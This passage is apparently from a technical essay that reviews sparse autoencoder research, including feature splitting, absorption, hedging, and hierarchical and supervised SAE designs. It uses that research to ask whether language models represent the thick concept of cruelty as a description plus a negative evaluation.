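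Meta-latents closely resemble the latents of smaller dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues replaced the directions in the meta-SAE with the most similar directions from ordinary dictionaries and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's accuracy fell only slightly. This is their main evidence that large dictionaries combine what smaller ones represent separately. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that latents share more structure in larger standard SAEs, which fits the same explanation.

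Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce canonical units, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. They also tested how well a single latent could predict known properties of a text, including whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. Across eight datasets, accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with dictionary size. Their study covered only two fairly small models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

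The Einstein example also shows that a meta-latent need not be part of a concept's meaning, since neither electricity nor the letter E is part of what it is to be Einstein. These meta-latents reflect associations that help reconstruct a direction. If a meta-SAE broke a cruelty latent down into suffering and badness, the badness could also be an association. The result would fit both a separabilist analysis of "cruel" and Väyrynen's suggestion that speakers convey the evaluation without it being part of the word's meaning.

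A compound latent isn't a mistake just because it has parts. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) treats compounds as a problem for purposes such as steering a model, but grants that Einstein may still be a good use of a latent. Levinson trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together, and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents by 7.5%. The two examples that Levinson describes in most detail both divide a word by sense. In one, an ordinary SAE had a single latent for "too", while the penalised SAE had one for the sense of "also" and another for the sense of "excessively". The "excessively" latent was active in contexts of regret or bad outcomes, so the penalty had not separated excess from its negative charge.

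### Are the finest latents the true features?

Researchers have interpreted feature splitting in two opposite ways. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would cluster tightly because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. A small dictionary has too few latents to separate the features in a cluster, so it summarizes them. On this view, the latents for "the" in algebra and "the" in machine learning are closer to the model's real features than the general latent for "the" in mathematical prose.

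Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the most fine-grained latents are composites. The model might have one feature for the word "the", another for mathematical prose and another for topology. A larger dictionary would then have latents for "the" in topology and "the" in algebra because these combinations are common, not because the model has a separate feature for each. If the dictionary had such a latent for every context in which "the" occurs, it might have no latent for the word alone.

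Till also described a drawback of composites. Suppose a model has three features. Two are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. An SAE with three latents may use one for each common feature alone and one for the pair, and leave out the rare feature. Adding latents may not solve this, because the two common features can combine in different proportions, and the SAE may use the extra latents for those combinations.

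Both readings predict that the latents from a split will point in similar directions, because they belong to one cluster or because they share a part. Similarity therefore does not favour one reading over the other. Till suggested checking whether the direction for a supposed composite is close to a weighted sum of the directions for its parts. Meta-SAEs do something like this, and their results favour the composite reading for many latents. But the results do not show that every fine latent is a composite, or that the parts are indivisible.

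The choice affects how to interpret a set of narrow cruelty latents. If the finest latents are the true features, the model represents many kinds of cruelty, and the general latent in a small dictionary only summarizes them. If they are composites, a latent for cruelty to animals might combine a feature for cruelty with one for animals. The cruelty feature could still be thick, because the composite reading does not require it to divide further into description and evaluation.

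### General latents can come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a general latent does not necessarily stay split once it has split, although one might expect it to on either reading. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, but many more narrow ones.

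Their clearest example of a returning latent concerns strings that begin with "a". At 512 latents, one latent was active on nearly all test strings that began with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". At 2,048, the general latent was still active on the "ah" strings but on only 24% of those with "ab", 34% of those with "ap" and 39% of those with "as", because latents for these prefixes were active instead. At 131,072, a general latent was active on at least 93% of each group, and every prefix also had its own latent.

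Peng and colleagues explain this with a comparison to chemistry, in which a learned direction can be a "molecule" made of several "atoms". Suppose a model has one feature for pets, one for dogs and one for cats:

- With one latent available, the SAE learns a direction that is mostly the pet feature, and the latent is active on every pet.
- With two, it learns pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat. No latent is active on every pet, although both directions still contain the pet feature.
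- With three, it can have one latent for pets in general, one for dogs and one for cats.

The number of active latents matters as well as the dictionary's size. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per text as the largest ones, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that most SAEs in use have too few active latents, and that too few or too many makes an SAE mix correlated features. But in the small artificial networks of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), a weak sparsity penalty let the number of features keep growing with the dictionary, while a stronger one made it level off. Anyone comparing cruelty latents across dictionary sizes would therefore have to vary sparsity too, or risk attributing its effects to size.

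It is unclear how far the result about returning latents extends. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies, which seems hard to reconcile with that result. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, and they recommend next testing the activations inside a model that writes text.

### Where might cruelty come apart?

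If description and valence are separate directions in the model, the results on composition suggest looking for them in a smaller dictionary or a meta-SAE rather than a larger standard dictionary. But separate latents save space in the blue square example because colours and shapes combine freely, and descriptions and valences mostly do not. Causing suffering usually goes with condemnation and giving freely with praise, so even a small dictionary may learn two compound latents, for cruelty and generosity, which would cover most of what four separate latents would.

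A meta-SAE has a better chance of finding a shared valence, because it picks out parts that many directions share. If the latents for cruelty, dishonesty and cowardice all contain the same direction for badness, one meta-latent could represent it. The dictionary would need enough such latents, and they would have to share one kind of badness. Gibbard's analysis of "lewd" gives some reason to doubt that they do.

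The results of Peng and colleagues also leave open a third possibility, which is a very large dictionary with enough active latents. Badness could then play the part of pets, while cruelty and dishonesty play the parts of dogs and cats. A middling dictionary would have only compounds, and a large one would add a general latent for badness that was active on all of them. This would look like component separation, but it would not show that the cruelty latent had become purely descriptive. The reason is an identity that Peng and colleagues use in their theory, written here for cruelty:

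z_bad·a_bad + z_cruel·a_cruel = (z_bad + λz_cruel)·a_bad + z_cruel·(a_cruel − λa_bad)

Each z is a feature's activity, each a is a feature's direction, and λ is any non-negative number. The two sides give the same activation vector. If every cruel act is also bad, they have the same latents active on every passage. The only difference is how much badness the cruelty direction contains, and nothing in a TopK SAE's training favors either version. Passages about cruelty with no badness in them would end this equivalence, because any λ above zero would then require the badness latent to be active where nothing was bad. Philosophers disagree about whether such passages are possible.

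## Does training favour one cruelty feature, or a description plus a valence?

Training often favours a single latent that combines description and valence, even if the language model stores them as separate directions. The sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents things that usually occur together. The strength of this effect depends on how often suffering and badness occur apart in the training text, and on how many latents the dictionary has. The evidence comes from calculations, small artificial datasets and features such as the first letter of a word.

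### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model represents the infliction of suffering with a direction d and negative valence with a direction v, where d and v are orthogonal unit vectors. Its activation is d + v on a cruel act and v on any other bad act, such as fraud. For now, d never occurs without v. This is the easiest case for a separabilist, because the model represents cruelty as the sum of a description and an evaluation.

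An SAE with two latents could learn d and v. It would reconstruct a cruel act by setting both latents to one, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could instead learn v and the fused direction (d + v)/√2, which has length one. A cruel act then activates only the fused latent, with a value of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything exactly and have a penalty of λ on other bad acts, so the fused dictionary has the lower loss. Its valence latent doesn't activate on cruel acts, and a researcher who read the passages that do activate it would interpret it as something like "bad, but not cruel".

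Now let d also occur alone, as in Putnam's example of the surgeon before anaesthesia. The fused dictionary handles this poorly. The best it can do is activate the fused latent at part strength, which leaves about half of the squared length of d unexplained and adds some badness that isn't there. With λ = 0.1, the loss on each kind of passage is:

| Passage | Latents for d and v | Latents for v and fused | Latents for all three |
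|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel act (d + v) | 0.195 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Other bad act (v) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Pain without badness (d) | 0.098 | 0.568 | 0.098 |

Most of these figures are slightly below the simple multiples of λ, because the penalty shrinks the active latents a little.

With two latents, the separate dictionary's loss is 0.056 higher than the fused dictionary's on each cruel act and 0.47 lower on each case of innocent pain. Its total loss is lower once there are about 12 cases of innocent pain per 100 cruel acts. At λ = 0.01, this threshold falls to just over 1 per 100. If the penalty counts active latents, as in a JumpReLU SAE, the fused latent lowers the penalty by λ on each cruel act, and at λ = 0.1 the threshold rises to about 20 per 100.

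A latent can also point somewhere between d and the fused direction. Near the threshold, tilting it about 20 degrees from d towards v lowers the total loss on cruelty and innocent pain by about 7% compared with either pure dictionary. The valence latent then activates on cruel acts at a little under two-thirds of its usual strength. This would look like component separation because two latents are active together, but the "descriptive" latent would contain some condemnation.

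With a third latent, full fusion returns, because the dictionary can have d, v and the fused direction and use whichever fits a passage best. The surgeon passage activates the latent for d, the fraudster passage the one for v, and the torturer passage only the fused one. The fused latent is the same kind of composition as a latent for a blue square. Suffering could then appear to have split into an innocent and a cruel subtype, although the model still built cruelty from two parts.

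But an SAE might have better uses for a third latent. Compared with the separate dictionary, the fused latent lowers the loss by 0.056 per cruel act. A latent for an unrelated feature of the same strength, which the dictionary did not yet cover, would lower the loss by about 0.90 each time the feature occurred, sixteen times as much. On these figures, a fused cruelty latent would become worthwhile only when the features still without latents were less than a sixteenth as common as cruelty. So if innocent pain is common enough, a medium-sized dictionary could have separate latents for description and valence, and a larger one could fuse them again.

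Peng and colleagues use a similar example to argue that training should find the separate parts. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves vocabulary and effort. But to mention a tree on its own, they would need another word meaning "no sidewalk", which would cancel the saving. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently good dictionary approximately recovers the model's most common features. One condition of the basic theorem is that each feature in any pair sometimes occurs without the other. The surgeon is a case of d without v, and the fraudster is a case of v without d.

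Their conclusion differs from that of the worked example partly because they limit sparsity differently. Their theorem caps the number of active latents for any passage, with no penalty for each latent used within that cap. If a passage about cruelty has a spare slot, using two latents instead of one adds no penalty, and separate latents are better if innocent pain ever occurs. The fused latent regains its advantage if the passage needs the extra slot for something else.

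In this example the model always has two clean directions, but the SAE may learn one fused latent, two separate latents or something in between, depending on the text, the sparsity penalty and the SAE's width. A fused cruelty latent is therefore no evidence that the model's concept of cruelty is indivisible.

### Absorption in language models

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named what happens to the valence latent in the example absorption. In absorption, a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific latent now covers. They call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child, and the child never occurs without the parent. In the simple version of the example, badness is the parent and inflicting suffering is the child.

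They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. Let δ measure how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has taken over, from 0 for none to 1 for all. When both features are present, the parent's latent has the value 1 − δ and the child's has the value 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total activity is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when absorption is complete. In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one, which can itself reduce the penalty. But the conclusion also holds if all directions have length one, because the total activity is then √(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

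Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by studying the first letter of a word, a feature whose correct value they knew. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property directly from the activations. They then compared the probes with latents from published SAEs, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

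One latent in the third layer seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but inactive on "short", even though the probe and the model both got that word right. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

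Two further experiments showed that the model used this information. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. Switching it off had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the latent's component along the probe's direction. A similar experiment on cruelty could test whether a cruelty latent contributes badness to the model while the general badness latent is inactive.

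"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, hundreds in all, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The reported rates are probably underestimates, because the measure counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved information about the letter to another token.

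The word "short" always starts with S, but writers sometimes describe cruelty without condemning it, as in Hare's example of an act that was fun because it was cruel. Chanin and colleagues tested a looser relation like this on artificial data, where the child feature occurred without the parent feature 5% of the time. Absorption became partial. When both features were present, the parent's latent had a value of 0.67 instead of 1 and the child's had a value of 1.05, much like the tilted latent in the worked example. So even if writers sometimes describe cruelty approvingly, a valence latent might not stay fully active on the other descriptions.

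They also found partial absorption when the parent's strength varied. A fused latent can only strengthen or weaken both of its parts together, so it can't represent one act as worse than another that causes the same suffering. The SAE corrected for this with the parent's latent, which was weakly active (0.22) when the parent was at full strength and inactive when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. If the badness of cruel acts varies in the same way, a valence latent might be weakly active on the worst ones and inactive on the rest.

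### Hedging in small dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different kind of mixing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an SAE without enough latents for two correlated features mixes some of one into the latent for the other. This mixing, which they call hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. Because the error is squared, reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing one exactly and missing the other completely.

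They demonstrated this with a single-latent SAE and data containing two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one and ignored the other. They then made the rarer feature occur only alongside the common one, in a fifth of the common feature's cases. The latent now contained about a quarter as much of the rarer feature as of the common one. If the common feature is badness and the rarer one is inflicting suffering, the result is a latent for badness with some suffering mixed in. If half of all bad acts were cruel, the proportion would rise to about 0.62, according to a calculation that leaves out the penalty and the constant terms.

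A stronger penalty did not help, because the mixed latent was active on the same examples as a pure one would be. When the rarer feature could also occur alone, a stronger penalty did help, because the mixed latent was then active more often. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the rarer one. A badness latent in a small dictionary might therefore contain some negative generosity and look like one end of a scale from bad to good, even if the model has no such scale.

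To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to each, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. If the old latents had been pure, adding new ones should not have changed them. As controls, they subtracted the movement along random directions and trained a copy without the extra latents for equally long. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present in the widest. In one SAE, a newly added latent represented links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links.

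A cruelty latent could therefore be a mixture in a small dictionary because of hedging and in a large one because of absorption. Comparing the encoder with the decoder distinguishes the two causes. Hedging adds the same mixture to both. Under absorption, the badness latent's decoder direction stays unmixed, but its encoder gains a negative component for suffering, which stops the latent from activating on cruel acts.

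### Could a badness latent be active on every cruel act?

In the simplest form of component separation, a badness latent is active whenever a cruelty latent is, and also on other bad acts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that an optimal dictionary cannot contain such a pair. The proof covers dictionary learning with the same kind of loss as a sparse autoencoder but no restriction on the encoder, and it makes no assumptions about how the data arose.

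For two latents A and B, whose decoder directions are at an angle θ, the condition is that −cos θ lies within the range of values B takes on passages where A is off. B's values are first shifted by subtracting its overall mean, then rescaled so that its lowest value is −1.

Suppose the latents are d and v, and suffering never occurs without badness. Whenever v is off, d is off too, so the range shrinks to the single point −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, meaning that the two latents point the same way. The pair fails because d and v are at right angles. The fused pair passes because each of its latents is sometimes active while the other is off. With the surgeon case included, the separate pair passes too. The condition then does not determine which pair is optimal, because it is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient.

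Dorrell explains splitting and absorption as two ways to satisfy the condition, since both turn nested categories into mutually exclusive ones. A similar condition covers features that have no latent. If "labrador" never occurs without "dog", and the dictionary has a latent only for dogs, the optimal dog latent includes some of the labrador direction. This is hedging again, and it happens even if the two directions are perpendicular.

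Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 latents that were active often enough, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to code, to French and German Wikipedia, or to other layers of the model. For example, one latent was active on French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it was active so widely that another latent, for words meaning "as" or "like", was never active without it.

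The GPT-2 result rules out only strict nesting, so it is weaker evidence against separate latents than it may seem. A few passages where the narrower latent is strongly active alone are enough to satisfy the condition, so a cruelty latent and a badness latent could be active together 99% of the time and still pass. The violations on other text are also a reason for caution. Passages written to illustrate cruelty differ from ordinary web text, so two latents might look nested in those passages but not in the training data.

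### When only the valence is left

So far, the risk has been that the general latent fails to fire. The SAE could instead keep a latent for badness and lose whatever distinguishes cruelty from dishonesty. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when training would favour this. They also call it absorption, but they use the term for specific features collapsing into a general one.

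In their model, every specific feature is the sum of a shared direction of length one and a direction of its own of length α. For vices, the shared part would be badness, and α would be the strength of the description relative to the valence. Suppose that a passage is about someone with k vices at once, and that each active latent costs λ. A separate latent for each vice gives a cost of kλ and no error. A single badness latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα², because it misses every description. The single latent is cheaper when

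λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With one vice, no sparsity penalty λ would favour dropping the description, because both options use one latent and only the specific one is accurate. With two vices and λ = 0.1, training would favour dropping the descriptions only if each were less than a quarter as long as the valence. In the worked example they are the same length, so λ would have to be twenty times as large. Thick concepts therefore seem unlikely to lose their descriptions in this way unless the descriptions are very weak or the penalty is very strong.

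The evidence for the formula is mixed. In 30 simulated settings, the point at which the other strategy began to have the lower loss was within about 5% of the prediction, but this test compared the two losses directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on such data, the results were close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. Their planned test in a small language model, Pythia-160m, failed. They had predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41, which they attribute to families having different numbers of members. They then developed a new measure, which compares how strongly decoder directions match a general concept, such as fruit, with how strongly they match its members. On held-out noun families, it gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers.

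In another experiment, they added either a general or a specific direction to the model's activations and measured how much more likely words for the general category became. Both directions had the same median effect. If a "badness" direction and a "cruelty" direction behaved like this, steering with them would not show whether the two are distinct.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging cannot explain their results, because the latents they examined had closely aligned encoder and decoder directions (median cosine 0.94). But hedging affects the encoder and decoder in the same way, so close alignment doesn't rule it out.

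### Do trained SAEs reach the optimum?

Most of these arguments are about which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training might not find that dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether it does, using artificial data in which the correct features were known. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In some pairs, one feature (the child) could occur only if the other (the parent) did. Mathematicians already know that the best dictionary for a single such pair has one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child together, which is the fused dictionary of the worked example.

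Plascencia trained 200 SAEs in ten settings and checked for two outcomes. Recovery meant that every feature had its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95. A merge meant that one latent was almost exactly a mixture of two features. Neither occurred in any of the SAEs. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but half of the features typically had no latent with a cosine above roughly 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the setting. They also used 12 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small random batches, also produced no recoveries or merges.

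Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents helped most, but only raised the share of features with a matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%. The number of nested pairs had little effect. Even with no nested pairs, training did not recover the features, so the failure was not specific to concepts that occur together.

These conditions were difficult, with four features per dimension and about eight active at a time, which is more crowded than in many artificial datasets. Plascencia also used the oldest SAE design, which lacks later improvements that revive unused latents or avoid shrinking active ones. In the absorption study's smaller datasets, which had only four perpendicular features, training did recover independent features and absorb nested ones. Absorption also appeared in real models in the first-letter experiments. The calculations therefore seem a reasonable guide to which solution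 training favours, but a poor guide to what an SAE finally learns.

A good score also wouldn't show that an SAE had found the right features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE could reconstruct passages about cruelty accurately without having a latent for suffering, for badness or for the two together.

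### One valence latent or two?

The worked example treats valence as badness alone. If a model has a single axis from bad to good, an SAE needs two latents to cover it, because a latent's activation can't be negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports many such opposed pairs among latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of those active on over 30% had a partner that pointed in nearly the opposite direction, so each pair represented one axis.

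These pairs seem to reflect something in the language model. Sun and colleagues took activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions that the dense latents covered, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the SAE learned dense latents again.

Dorrell worked out when an SAE should represent a single quantity with one latent and when it should use an opposed pair. If the penalty is weak and the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the data, the best solution uses one latent. Otherwise it uses two. The SAE's constant term settles at the median of the data, and each latent covers one side of it. If the quantity is badness and most passages contain none, the median is zero and the other passages all lie above it, so one latent is enough.

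An axis from bad to good is different because neutral passages lie in the middle, not at the minimum. If most text is neutral, the median is also neutral, with bad passages on one side and good ones on the other. By Dorrell's reasoning, the SAE would then need an opposed pair of latents, even if both good and bad evaluations were rare. Sun and colleagues found that opposed pairs become much more common as latents become denser, which suggests that pairs of rarely active latents are unusual. This is evidence that good and bad do not share one axis, but it is weak because neither study looked for valence.

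An opposed pair of latents might also not represent valence, even if it separated praise from blame in one passage. Sun and colleagues describe pairs in the middle layers that seem to track the topics that matter in a particular text. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers used these pairs to steer the model's continuations, then asked another language model to judge which of the two latents each continuation matched. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. Such a pair could separate a cruel character from a kind one in one story and distinguish between two cities in another.

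## Can a dictionary be trained to keep general features alongside specific ones?

Researchers can train a dictionary this way, at least for simple features such as the first letter of a word. Several designs change the training objective so that a general latent stays active when a more specific one is active. None of the tests described below involved moral terms. The designs might keep a badness latent active on cruel acts, but cruelty seems to need two parent latents, and some of the designs allow only one.

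### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an SAE named after Russian nesting dolls, because it contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. The version for Gemma 2 2B works as follows:

1. The encoder computes 65,536 latents and keeps only the largest values, so that a chosen number of latents, such as 40, are active on an average token.
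2. The decoder rebuilds the activation five times. It uses the first 2,048 latents alone, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them.
3. The loss adds up the five squared errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

The first 2,048 latents contribute to every reconstruction, and one reconstruction uses only them. They lower the loss most by covering properties that many passages share, and the later latents can specialise.

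In the previous section's worked example with two latents, fusing suffering and badness lowered the loss by 0.056 per cruel act. Suppose the badness latent also forms an inner dictionary by itself. If it is inactive on a cruel act, the inner dictionary reconstructs neither the suffering nor the badness, and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. Keeping the badness latent active now gives a much lower loss, and the second latent only has to add the suffering, which would be component separation.

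The separation might not be clean, because the inner dictionaries are small and therefore prone to hedging. If a fifth of bad acts are cruel and suffering never occurs without badness, the best badness latent in this example, ignoring the sparsity penalty, contains about an eighth as much suffering as badness, which is half the share in an SAE with only one latent.

In the first-letter test, with 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

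The researchers also studied a small model trained on children's stories. When the dictionary of a standard SAE grew from 300 latents to 1,000, a latent for female words stopped firing on the name "Lily" because of absorption. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had a general latent for female words without such gaps.

Another test is closer to the problem of cruelty because it involves properties that tend to occur together, such as being a nurse and being female. The researchers trained a classifier on data that exaggerated such a link, switched off the latents that carried the unwanted property, and measured the classifier's accuracy afterwards. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the other designs. But gender and profession are clearly separate properties, so the test shows only that these SAEs are better at separating properties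 that can be separated.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that Matryoshka SAEs trained on image models reduced ordinary absorption. But when a general and a specific latent were both active, the general one still tended to weaken as the specific one grew stronger. If latents for moral terms behaved this way, a badness latent could be active on all cruel acts but respond most weakly to the cruellest ones.

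### Selecting latents by their effect on the model

A Matryoshka SAE favours latents that help with reconstruction. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead select latents by their influence on the language model's predictions. They train a Matryoshka SAE and score each latent in its smallest dictionary by multiplying the latent's activity by how sensitive the model's next-token error is to the latent's direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set becomes the core of a new SAE, where it contributes to every reconstruction, and they repeat the process.

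After seven cycles, the researchers had a core of 197 latents. SAEs built on it showed less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but their latents became much harder to interpret automatically when few could be active at once. As a control, the researchers tried a random core of the same size, and the SAE almost stopped using it during training.

In the main version, core latents don't count toward the limit on active latents, so a badness latent in the core could stay active on cruel acts without displacing another latent. To enter the core, it would need a strong effect on the model's next-word prediction. Only the encoder directions carry over from one SAE to the next, so two SAEs with the same core could detect badness in similar passages but differ in what the badness latent adds to the reconstruction.

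### Trees of latents

Unlike the designs so far, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) specifies which general latent goes with each specific one. Each latent is either at the top of a tree or has exactly one parent, and a latent with a parent can be active only when that parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. During training, the method moves unused latents to parents that are active often or whose passages the SAE reconstructs badly.

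On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. But many of their latents were never active, and some of the parent-child pairs made no sense. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so the children mostly represented separate cases, as in a subtype split.

Cao and colleagues also showed that two latents can look like parent and child without being related in meaning. One latent responded mainly to words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. They therefore argue that a latent counts as a parent only if its direction also helps to reconstruct the child's concept. A researcher looking for the parents of cruelty would need a similar check, because otherwise a latent that is weakly active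 on most text would look like a parent of almost every other latent.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each top-level latent its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active and then activates a single sublatent. The representation of a corgi, for example, is the direction for dogs plus a direction for what makes a corgi different from other dogs. On Gemma 2 2B, the design improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. However, the sublatents are not always more specific versions of their parents. One latent for marriage had a sublatent for divorce. When Grandien and colleagues trained this design on image models, the sublatents were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

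A tree that placed cruelty under badness would settle part of the philosophical question in advance. The cruelty latent could be active only when the badness latent was, even on Hare's example of an act that was fun because it was cruel. Cruelty would then always come with a negative evaluation, but only because the SAE's structure required it. If the tree instead placed cruelty under causing suffering, the cruelty latent could miss Putnam's case of the wasted talent, whose victim never feels any pain.

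### A latent with two parents

Cruelty is a way of being bad, like dishonesty, and a way of causing suffering, like surgery without anaesthetic. A latent for cruelty could therefore have two parents, one for badness, which is an evaluation, and one for causing suffering, which is a description, at least for separabilists. A Tree SAE can record only one of these relations. The same is true of the design in *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a series of SAEs together with the parent-child links between their latents. The other parent latent could still be active on cruel acts, because a tree does not stop latents it doesn't link from being active together, but the tree would not show the connection.

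Muchane and colleagues' design allows several top-level latents to be active at once. Cruelty could then have one sublatent under badness and another under suffering. But an act that was both cruel and dishonest could activate only one of the sublatents for cruelty and dishonesty under badness.

Matryoshka SAEs have no built-in links between latents, so both general latents can be active alongside a cruelty latent. Researchers can look for parents after training. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that some latents had more than one candidate parent in a comparison of dictionaries of different sizes. The researchers kept only the closest parent to make the diagram easier to read, so a published diagram that shows cruelty under a single heading could be missing a second parent.

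Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, designed an SAE in which a latent can have no parents, one or several. Their method compares whole sets of parents, uses the resulting graph to adjust the dictionary, and then recomputes the graph. They first tested it on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. It identified every set of parents, while Tree SAE and Luo and colleagues' design found none of the eight parent pairs.

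On Gemma 2 2B, about 65% of the latents had no parents or children. Among those with parents, 24% had more than one. A language model that did not know which method had produced each relation judged 75% of the multi-parent relations meaningful. One latent, for appellants in lawsuits, had three parents: a latent for appeals in court, one for words such as "appeal", and one for the parties to a case. All three parents were active on 91% of the tokens where the appellant latent was active. The appellant latent was active on 99% of the tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent was. These parents also differ in kind, since one responds to the form of a word and another to a legal role.

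The method splits the direction of a latent into shares of its parents' directions and a remainder. For cruelty this would be

d_cruel = δ₁d_suffering + δ₂d_bad + r

where neither δ can be negative and r is what the parents leave unexplained. The method then moves the parents' shares out of the specific latent and adds them to the activity of the parent latents. Applied to cruelty, it would carry out component separation deliberately.

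The method also accepts a relation only if the specific latent improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. If cruelty were just suffering plus badness, the remainder r would be zero and the method would reject the relation as redundant. If cruelty did appear with these two parents, the remainder might be the agent's motive, or the connection between the suffering and the badness that even the simplest separabilist analysis includes. It could also be an association outside the concept, like the capital E in the direction for Einstein. A remainder would therefore not by itself be evidence for inseparabilism.

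### Telling the SAE what to find

A more direct approach is to label the concepts in advance. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary SAE on GPT-2, then reserves one latent for each concept and continues training with labelled examples. In the simpler experiment, the concepts were six kinds of fact about a person, such as birth city. Swapping one concept's latent for another's changed the model's answer as intended in 94.8% of cases.

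One objection to supervised SAEs is that the match between concepts and latents comes from the supervision and need not reflect how the model organises the information, as Yang and colleagues accept. A researcher who supplied labels for suffering and badness would probably get a latent for each, provided the activations contained enough information to predict the labels. This could happen even if the model had a separate direction for every vice, because one latent can learn to detect many directions.

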